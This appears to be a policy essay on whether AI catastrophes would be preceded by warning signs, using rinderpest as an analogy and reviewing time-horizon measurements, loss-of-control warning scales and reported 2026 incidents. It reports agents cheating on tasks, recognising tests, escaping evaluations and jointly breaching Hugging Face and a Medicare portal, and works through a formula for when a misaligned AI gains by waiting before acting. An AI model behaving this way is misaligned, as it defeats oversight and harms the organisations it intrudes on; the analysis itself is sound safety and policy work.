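A developer can choose who uses its model and train it to refuse dangerous requests. Those controls lose much of their value once someone publishes the parameters of a model with similar ability. Anyone with enough computing power can then run this *open-weight model*, remove its safeguards and keep it for good. The time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones is the closest equivalent to the years rinderpest spent north of the Zambezi.

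Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models generally lag closed ones by about four months. On cyberattacks, AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026. If the lag stays the same, an open-weight model with similar cyber abilities would appear roughly between early January and early April 2027. AISI published its Zero Energy result on 1 December, one to four months before such a model would be expected. Because the safeguards were switched off, the result was a good guide to what a later open-weight model could do, though a poor one to what the public could do with Astra in December.

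The lag measures the delay on one route only. An attacker could also steal a closed model's parameters on the day training ends, or try to trick the model into helping. In a set of tests of such tricks, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one request in twelve still got through. If every attempt had the same independent chance, eight attempts would give an about even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so a persistent attacker would probably do worse.

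None of this delay applies to loss of control, where the danger starts inside the company that built the model.

### How fast abilities are growing

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It gives the same tasks to models and to skilled people and records how long the people take. If a model completes half of the tasks that take a person two hours, its 50% *time horizon* is two hours. In January 2026 METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time by AISI and Anthropic are closer to four months.

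METR researchers updated the measure on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and Faisal does not give the success rate for the week-long tasks.

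Time horizons have become hard to measure because testers need tasks longer than the models can manage. In May METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then, and the November update added longer ones. But at the latest rate, the horizon would grow from a work week to a work month in about two doublings, or a little over seven months, and would reach a work year in less than two years. To time a person on a year-long task, METR would have to pay someone to work on it for a year, and the horizon would double three times before that person finished.

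Models can also cheat on the tasks. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored these attempts, so METR could not give a single reliable figure.

The measure also favours work that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement in the November update. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models managing much shorter tasks in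 real research. He finds that the horizon inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart had predicted.

Some evidence also suggests that public measurements lag behind events. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors) summarises METR's November investigation of Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities had been advancing since October 2025 at about twice the earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times). The faster rate is clear only if the data include models that Anthropic uses internally but has not released. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted much of the report.

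Naam's evidence and METR's are compatible. Models may do worse on messy real work than on tests, even as the best ones improve faster than outsiders can see. An alarm based on time horizons will sound too early if time horizons overstate what models can do in practice, and too late if the best models are unreleased.

### What an alarm at a quarter of the dangerous level would give

Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at some time horizon *D*, and that a government sets its alarm at a lower horizon *A*. If horizons double every *T* months, the lead time is

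L = T × log₂(D/A)

The base-2 logarithm of the dangerous level divided by the alarm level is the number of doublings between them. An alarm set at a quarter of the dangerous level leaves two doublings, or eight months of warning if each doubling takes four months.

| Assumption | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Alarm at a quarter of the dangerous level, doubling every 4 months | 8 months |
| Same alarm, doubling every 3.6 months | about 7 months |
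| Same alarm, doubling every 89 days | about 6 months |
| Doubling every 4 months, but the dangerous level is half of what planners assumed | 4 months |
| Doubling every 4 months, which speeds up to every 2 months when the alarm sounds | 4 months |
| Alarm at a sixteenth of the dangerous level, doubling every 4 months | 16 months |

Each halving of the alarm level adds only one doubling to the lead time, so planners have to decide how many false alarms to accept for each extra four months. The dangerous level affects lead time just as much, because halving it removes one doubling, but planners cannot choose it. Nobody knows what that level is for any mass-casualty harm from AI. Theory supplies a threshold for infectious disease, a reproduction number of 1, but there is no established link between an AI's ability to complete tasks of a certain length and its ability to cause many deaths.

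Delays then reduce the usable lead time. If the alarm depended on a published test, and publication took three months, as it did with Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra, five of the eight months would remain to understand the warning, decide and act. Governments also need new tests as old ones become too easy. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, and at a four-month doubling time the models' horizon would have grown about 2.4-fold in that time. AISI also lacked its most sensitive instrument for part of 2026. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after an incident in August and could resume most of its testing only around 1 October.

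For an attacker who needs an open-weight model, the lag adds four to seven months to the eight months, for a total of 12 to 15. For loss of control, the lag adds nothing, and the time the developer has already been using the model internally is subtracted from the eight months.

### Exposure to AI failures

Exposure to AI is the least measured of the four quantities, although the historical death tolls depended at least as much on exposure as on the strength of the disease. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that failures of advanced models could widely disrupt essential services and infrastructure networks. There is no standard figure for how many hospitals, waterworks or power companies depend on the same model, or how long they could operate without it.

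To see why the concentration matters, suppose ten water companies each use an AI system to run their plants, and each system has a 1% chance of serious failure in any year. If the systems are unrelated, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is practically zero. If all ten run the same model and always fail together because of a shared flaw, the chance is 1%. Both cases average one company failure every ten years, so a regulator who counted past failures could not easily tell them apart and would need to survey which company uses which model.

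The NCSC's advice after Zero Energy suggests several things to measure. It tells organisations to establish which of their systems are connected to the internet and who owns them, to take offline any systems they cannot patch or monitor, and to be able to isolate compromised systems while keeping critical services running. A government could ask each operator of an essential service for those facts and for the number of days it could work by hand. It could also record how long services take to recover from real attacks. Engadget reports that some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered hack. That is a single measurement, from a service whose interruption mostly causes people to lose money and time.

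Exposure could give the longest notice of any indicator. The Irish poverty inquiry of 1835 identified the people at greatest risk ten years before blight reached them. Measuring exposure does not show whether or when a failure will come, but people can reduce exposure without knowing what will fail, as they could have in Ireland without understanding the blight.

### Seven indicators and the levels built on them

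Tests of ability do not show whether a model would act against its operators. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed a warning scale for that. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to track threats. They list seven kinds of behaviour to watch for:

- scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that operators do not share
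- manipulation of vulnerable users or of operators
- deception, the systematic creation of false beliefs
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown or correction
- unauthorised resource acquisition, such as obtaining access or data beyond what operators allow
- goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of a goal that matched the intended one in training but not elsewhere
- drift, the gradual loss of good behaviour over repeated deployments

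They distinguish these *indicators*, which are possible behaviours, from *indications*, which are documented cases. The number and spread of indications determine the warning level.

| Level | Main conditions | Reached by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere | Passed before the scale existed |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests | Yes |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator | Yes, in the Institute's own rating |
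| 3 | A consistent pattern across deployments, or two or more indicators in the same system | Arguably |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm | On one reading of the wording |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, and harm at scale | No |

The scale's lower levels carry little information as warnings because they had already been reached when the scale was published. By then, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had examples of all seven indicators from experiments, research and real use. They declined to say which level applied, but several research findings on the same indicator are enough for Level 2.

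The middle levels are more useful, but their wording is ambiguous. In August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rated three sets of incidents in which models had acted on real systems without authorisation at Level 2. In the most serious case, an agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer. Yet the paper identified three indicators in that case: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. Two indicators in one system are a condition for Level 3, and three in a single case are a condition for Level 4. The schema does not make clear whether Level 4 requires all of its conditions or only one. If it requires all of them, the incidents fall short, because they were not widespread and AISI found no evidence of harm from the most serious case.

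In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explains that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. According to the report, such systems may already be in use at scale by Level 4. A government that waits for Level 4 would therefore have little usable lead time, so Level 3 is the last level that could serve as an early warning. To do so, it would need a rule that two people could apply to the same incident and get the same answer.

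The scale also doesn't adjust the number of incidents for how often agents run. Anthropic found unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. If agents ran a hundred times as often next year and behaved the same, there would be a hundred times as many incidents, and the level might rise even though no model had become less controllable. Reporting incidents per thousand runs, at a stated task difficulty, would distinguish a change in behaviour from a change in use. The total still matters for the amount of harm, so it would make sense to publish both.

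A more serious problem is that the scale may not register an attack by people at all. A terrorist could give a task to an obedient open-weight model, which could comply without scheming, deceiving anyone or acquiring resources. The Institute designed the scale for loss of control, so this is a limit on its scope rather than a mistake. But if a government used it as a general alarm for AI, the scale could still be at Level 1 on the day of a mass-casualty attack.

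In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, proposed a different scale, based on severity. A deviation causes some harm, but less than the economic loss at which the US government treats an event as national. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control is clearer than anything in the Institute's levels because it's a sum of money. But the scale can classify an event only after the damage has happened, so it is better suited to recording disasters than to predicting them.

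### Where the comparison with pathogens fails

Cattle deaths in Eritrea were a precursor of cattle deaths at the Cape because the same virus caused both. A solved cyber range has a much weaker connection to mass deaths, because an intruder would still have to choose a target that people's lives depend on, get past human defenders and cause physical damage that nobody could repair in time. A high score is therefore evidence that one necessary step has become easier, but the other steps may still be hard. For the same reason, the biological trial measured whole tasks done by hand, not just exam questions.

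Unlike the Zambezi, which held back rinderpest without anyone deciding that it should, the lag between closed and open-weight models depends on decisions by companies that keep their models private and by others that publish theirs. One release can end that lag within a day. More than one company may also develop the same ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts soon after Anthropic's model first did, so restricting one company's model would not have contained the ability.

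Unlike pathogens, some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test, so a low score can mean either that a model lacks an ability or that it did not show it.

Defenders can use the same abilities as attackers. An organisation can ask a model to search its own network for flaws and repair them before attackers find them, so risk could fall even as cyber scores rise, if defenders act faster. With rinderpest, defenders gained a similar advantage only after the disease had reached southern Africa. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, which many probably cannot do.

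Rinderpest's death rate also stayed much the same as it spread south, so an estimate from Ethiopia was still useful in Matabeleland years later. But AI abilities change between the measurement and the event. After Zero Energy, the NCSC advised treating any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

Bayes' rule is also harder to apply to AI. For plague or influenza, historians can at least look for disasters that came without a signal and signals that led to nothing. No mass-casualty AI event is on record, so nobody can estimate what share of such events a given signal would precede. Until one happens, only false alarms can accumulate. Some of these may look false only because someone acted on them in time, so warnings that keep preventing harm will appear less and less reliable.

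## Whether an AI catastrophe would be preceded by smaller ones

AI safety researchers use the term *warning shot* for an AI failure serious enough for people to notice but small enough for them to survive and learn from. Even if warning shots came before a mass-casualty event, people might not act on them. Soga's forecast of rinderpest, for example, was early and largely right, but the Cape government did little in response.

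### Why no event might settle the matter

The best-known argument against waiting for a clear signal is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Yudkowsky starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had groups of three students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. In five of the eight groups, nobody reported the smoke. Students who were alone reported it 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

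Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back from reacting to signs of danger for fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving the building is no longer embarrassing. He expects no equivalent for AGI because people will be able to explain away every sign. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, the main lesson was that a machine could play chess without being generally intelligent. The first impressive feats tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had overestimated.

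Yudkowsky adds that even insiders misjudge how close a breakthrough is. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky chose these cases because the breakthrough came soon, and he concedes that many people who said "fifty years" were right. But AISI made a similar mistake in its prediction about Zero Energy.

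Yudkowsky's argument would still hold if smaller AI failures were common, because his claim is about how people respond. On his account, people would detect the failures but never finish understanding them or deciding what to do about them.

Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, replies that fire alarms don't work this way even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by unresponsive actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was ringing. She argues that people deal with most dangers as evidence accumulates, discussion grows and a few individuals risk embarrassment early, and that fear of looking silly slows this process but doesn't stop it.

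Grace's evidence about alarms is thin, mostly videos, anecdotes and social media posts. But Britain's response to cattle plague fits her account, because Parliament acted in 1866 after months of rising case counts, without any single alarm. Britain could withstand that delay because it lost perhaps 7% of its cattle. Grace says the process doesn't look obviously up to the challenge of AI.

### Why a survivable disaster might teach the wrong lesson

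In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They argue that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake that left people time to shut it down. Any disaster that people survived would therefore, in their view, come from a much weaker system, and people might draw the wrong conclusion from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a pathogen, for instance, AI companies could say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

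A survivable AI disaster would be a poor warning of a catastrophe if the two had different mechanisms. For example, African herders who had seen lung-sickness kill cattle had learned nothing about rinderpest, a different cattle disease.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people respond well to shocks. They point to research that makes viruses deadlier or more contagious. Scientists still dispute whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident, yet such research remained largely unrestricted worldwide in August 2025. But that is one case, and Britain responded well to its second and third outbreaks of rinderpest, when the authorities slaughtered infected cattle at once. The difference may be that by 1872 nobody in authority doubted what the disease was or what stopped it.

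After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers lack that kind of knowledge about their systems' failures. When a model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what produced it.

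*The Lemoine Effect* describes how early alarms can use up people's attention. It names the effect after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that one of the company's models was sentient. The most easily alarmed person raises each concern too early, others correctly dismiss it, and the concern is then hard to raise again after the technology has improved. American officials had a similar experience with influenza vaccine after 1976. Yudkowsky and Soares say that earlier laboratory reports of models trying to escape caused little public reaction. But when agents did leave a test environment in July 2026, members of Congress were drafting bills within a week, so people had not become too used to the idea to react.

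### A system that waits until it can win

A more radical argument implies that there would be no smaller failures at all. Suppose a system has a goal that its operators would oppose. They would stop and retrain it if it pursued the goal while it was weak, but they couldn't if it behaved well until it was strong enough. A system able to work this out would behave well until then, so years without an incident would be equally likely whether the system was safe or waiting.

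The incentive to wait depends on three quantities: *p*, the system's chance of success if it acts now, *P*, its chance if it acts later, and *s*, the chance that it still exists with the same goal by then. Waiting is better for it when

s × P > p

If an AI system had a 10% chance of succeeding now and a 90% chance later, waiting would be better unless its chance of lasting until then were below about 11%. Developers retrain and replace their models every few months, so that chance could be low, and a system that expected to be replaced might act early and fail. However, if it expected its successor to share its goal, being replaced would not give it a reason to act early.

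The argument also requires a system that has a stable goal, estimates its own chances well, and can hide the goal from everyone who tests it. Nobody has shown whether present training methods can produce such a system. According to a Lawfare review of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled what will happen before the first superhuman system.

The argument that an AI might wait to act until it was capable enough to succeed applies to loss of control. An attacker using an obedient model may also wait for a better one, but there are many possible attackers, and some will be impatient or incompetent, so smaller attacks may come first.

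### Why smaller failures may come first

AI abilities are uneven, so a model can be better than most professionals at finding software flaws and still misjudge whether it has permission to use them or whether anyone is watching. Such a system would probably overestimate *p* and act too soon. The argument about waiting holds only if judgement and concealment improve at least as fast as the dangerous abilities do.

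Developers also run their models so many times that they can observe rare behaviour. Anthropic found unauthorised access in about one test run in 23,500. At that rate, 100,000 independent runs would have a 99% chance of producing at least one case. But runs of the same model are not fully independent, because every copy has the same parameters. If training had produced a disposition to wait before misbehaving, all the copies would share it, and 100,000 runs would be no more likely to reveal it than a few runs.

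Weaker models usually come before stronger ones. Developers build each generation with methods similar to those used for the last, so a flaw in the method should show up in models too weak to do great harm. A developer could then correct the method. But if it trained away only the visible behaviour, the next model might have the same flaw and show it less often.

The sizes of past disasters also support the expectation that smaller AI disasters would precede a catastrophe. If deaths from AI disasters had a tail as fat as the one Cirillo and Taleb estimated for epidemics, there would be about 70 disasters with more than a thousand deaths for every one with more than a million. The first to pass a thousand deaths would have about a 1.4% chance of also passing a million.

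That calculation treats disasters as independent draws from a fixed distribution, which is reasonable for accidents and many kinds of attack. It fails for an AI system that waits to attack, because waiting removes the small and middle-sized events. It is also less reliable if AI abilities grow quickly, since the first serious attack might come from a model far more capable than the one used in the last failed attempt. Engineered pathogens are a particular worry because the death toll depends mostly on how the disease spreads, so even the first successful attack could kill an enormous number of people.

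### Models that recognise a test

Rinderpest made oxen ill in the same way in a veterinary station as on the road from Bulawayo, so Koch's trials near Kimberley were evidence about herds elsewhere, even if conditions differed. A language model can sometimes tell that it is being tested, and this *evaluation awareness* can make it behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that, in one experimental run, the share of tests in which a model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%. Models took fewer covert actions when the researchers altered the reasoning to describe the situation as a test, and more when they altered it to describe the situation as real. The models therefore behaved well at least partly because they were aware that they might be under evaluation.

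Later results are similar. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, reported such remarks in about 13% of transcripts from its automated tests. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. In February 2026, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment because the model remarked on being tested so often that the results would have been weak evidence either way. These percentages come from different tests, so they don't form a trend. They are also minimum estimates of how often models recognise tests, since a model can do so without writing it down.

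A simple case shows how this distorts a warning. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real situations of some kind and never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, the measured rate is

measured rate = 10% × (1 − a)

When the rate of evaluation awareness, *a*, is 2%, the test measures a misbehaviour rate of 9.8%. The measured rate is 7.9% when *a* is 20.6%, and 1% when *a* is 90%. A regulator who saw it fall from 9.8% to 1% might conclude that the model had become ten times safer, although its behaviour outside tests had not changed. Publishing the rate of evaluation awareness alongside the misbehaviour rate would at least help readers notice this error.

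Recognising a test does not always improve an AI's behaviour. In its August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face breach, METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the evaluation was scored. Their awareness of being graded contributed to an attack on a real company.

### The incidents of summer 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

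Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. It also reports that OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that the agents were its own. OpenAI had worked this out only the day before, nine days after the attack began. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI had not noticed an intrusion lasting several days.

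News of a second incident took far longer to reach the people concerned. An AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, on 18 June. The government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. It isn't clear from these dates how much of the delay was in detecting the access and how much was in reporting it. At METR's fastest doubling time, 89 days, the models involved would be nearly one doubling out of date by the time such a warning arrived.

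The problem affected more than one developer. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had also broken into outside organisations during badly configured evaluations, the earliest in April.

### Whether these were warning shots

The breaches fit the definition in that people noticed them, survived them and had the chance to learn from them. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Fortune (2026) that the Hugging Face attack should be a wake-up call about loss of control, since no human directed or intended it and it caused real harm. Fortune asked whether the attack was AI's Three Mile Island, after the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania that turned many Americans against nuclear power. The Institute for Security and Technology's Level 2 rating was more cautious.

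The incidents were good precursor signals of further unauthorised action by AI agents on computer systems. They showed that agents would exceed their limits without being told to, that hundreds could act together, and that a leading developer could fail to notice. The last finding matters most for mass-casualty harm, because estimates of lead time for loss of control assume that the developer detects the problem early. In July, the victim published before the developer did.

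The breaches were much weaker evidence about mass deaths. Nobody is known to have died, and a break-in, like a solved cyber range, is only one step towards killing people. The breaches also provided no evidence about biological weapons or about what an attacker could do with an obedient model. They don't refute the argument about waiting either, because people caught only the agents that acted openly enough to be noticed, and a system that was waiting would not be among them.

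At least some systems fail early and visibly, which counts against the claim that the first visible failure of control would also be the last. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, noted another rise in cyber incidents in mid-November, though the affected organisations mostly denied they were attacks and blamed overloaded systems or rushed software updates. If such explanations are often true, the next real attack will be harder to pick out.

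### How companies responded

Companies acted first. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

The strongest measure came in late September, when OpenAI paused most training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. News agencies gave different reasons. One cited an agent that had bypassed a network restriction on 20 September, and another cited agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. These steps were costly, and no law required them.

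None of the pauses lasted long. By mid-November, about seven weeks after the September pause, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2. The companies may have fixed the problems that led them to pause, but outsiders could not easily check, even though both had promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside them.

### Whether the response reached the law

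In the week of OpenAI's disclosure, members of both parties in Congress proposed legislation that would let federal authorities halt AI models and require independent security audits. According to Rep. Lieu's office, one bill would cover companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI and fine violators up to $20 million a day. But by 17 September, 11 AI bills had passed committee and none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

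Letters to the company achieved little more. On 31 July House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing, and complained that the company had apparently failed to detect the attack in real time. Altman had spent part of late July in Washington arguing for a quick release of his newest model. Representative Greg Casar asked for the agents' logs. A follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office (2026) called OpenAI's reply of 31 August "insufficient" because the company had not released the logs.

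The White House chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. In early October he set up a Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). On 3 December the companies agreed to dates for some of the controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). One is a process to keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", which is close to what went wrong in the summer.

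The Justice Department responded with a unit, announced on 5 November, that addresses a different danger. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its purpose as stopping foreign states and criminals from misusing American AI and protecting the country's lead. The summer's incidents involved neither problem. This resembles the misreading that Yudkowsky and Soares predicted, although the accord's new controls show that the government partly understood the incidents.

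The table sets out the main measures as they stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Binding? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Training pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic | No, company decisions | August to autumn 2026 |
| White House accord | No | Outside auditor by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| California's frontier AI law | Yes | Since January 2026, before the incidents |
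| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | January 2027 |
| Illinois's annual independent audits | Yes | From 2028 |
| SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills in Congress | Only if passed | Most of SAFE AI after 18 months |

Tam summarizes the state laws in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. California's requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and New York had settled its law by April. Both were already law when the summer's breaches happened, so neither can be a response to them. This is a point in favour of preparing laws before a warning shot.

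Voters did respond, which supports Grace's picture of slowly growing concern. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from the November congressional elections in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But the question combined the two, and many people object to data centres because of electricity bills and water use. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) attributes the added urgency in early December to a scandal involving the chip-maker Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese spy, which is unrelated to models escaping their tests.

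The three AI bills now before Congress are stronger than those of July. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator able to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside the companies and let the regulator limit how fast AI abilities grow. House members have founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which will investigate the causes of incidents and inform Congress's response, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The caucus is the closest thing so far to a standing body for interpreting warning shots, but it cannot compel companies to hand over their logs.

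Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, so a strict bill might need to survive a veto. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member votes, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. In early December the SAFE AI Act had one Republican sponsor.

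Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, only some of its measures would take effect soon. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the Act became law. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, models would by then manage tasks about 23 times as long as when it became law.
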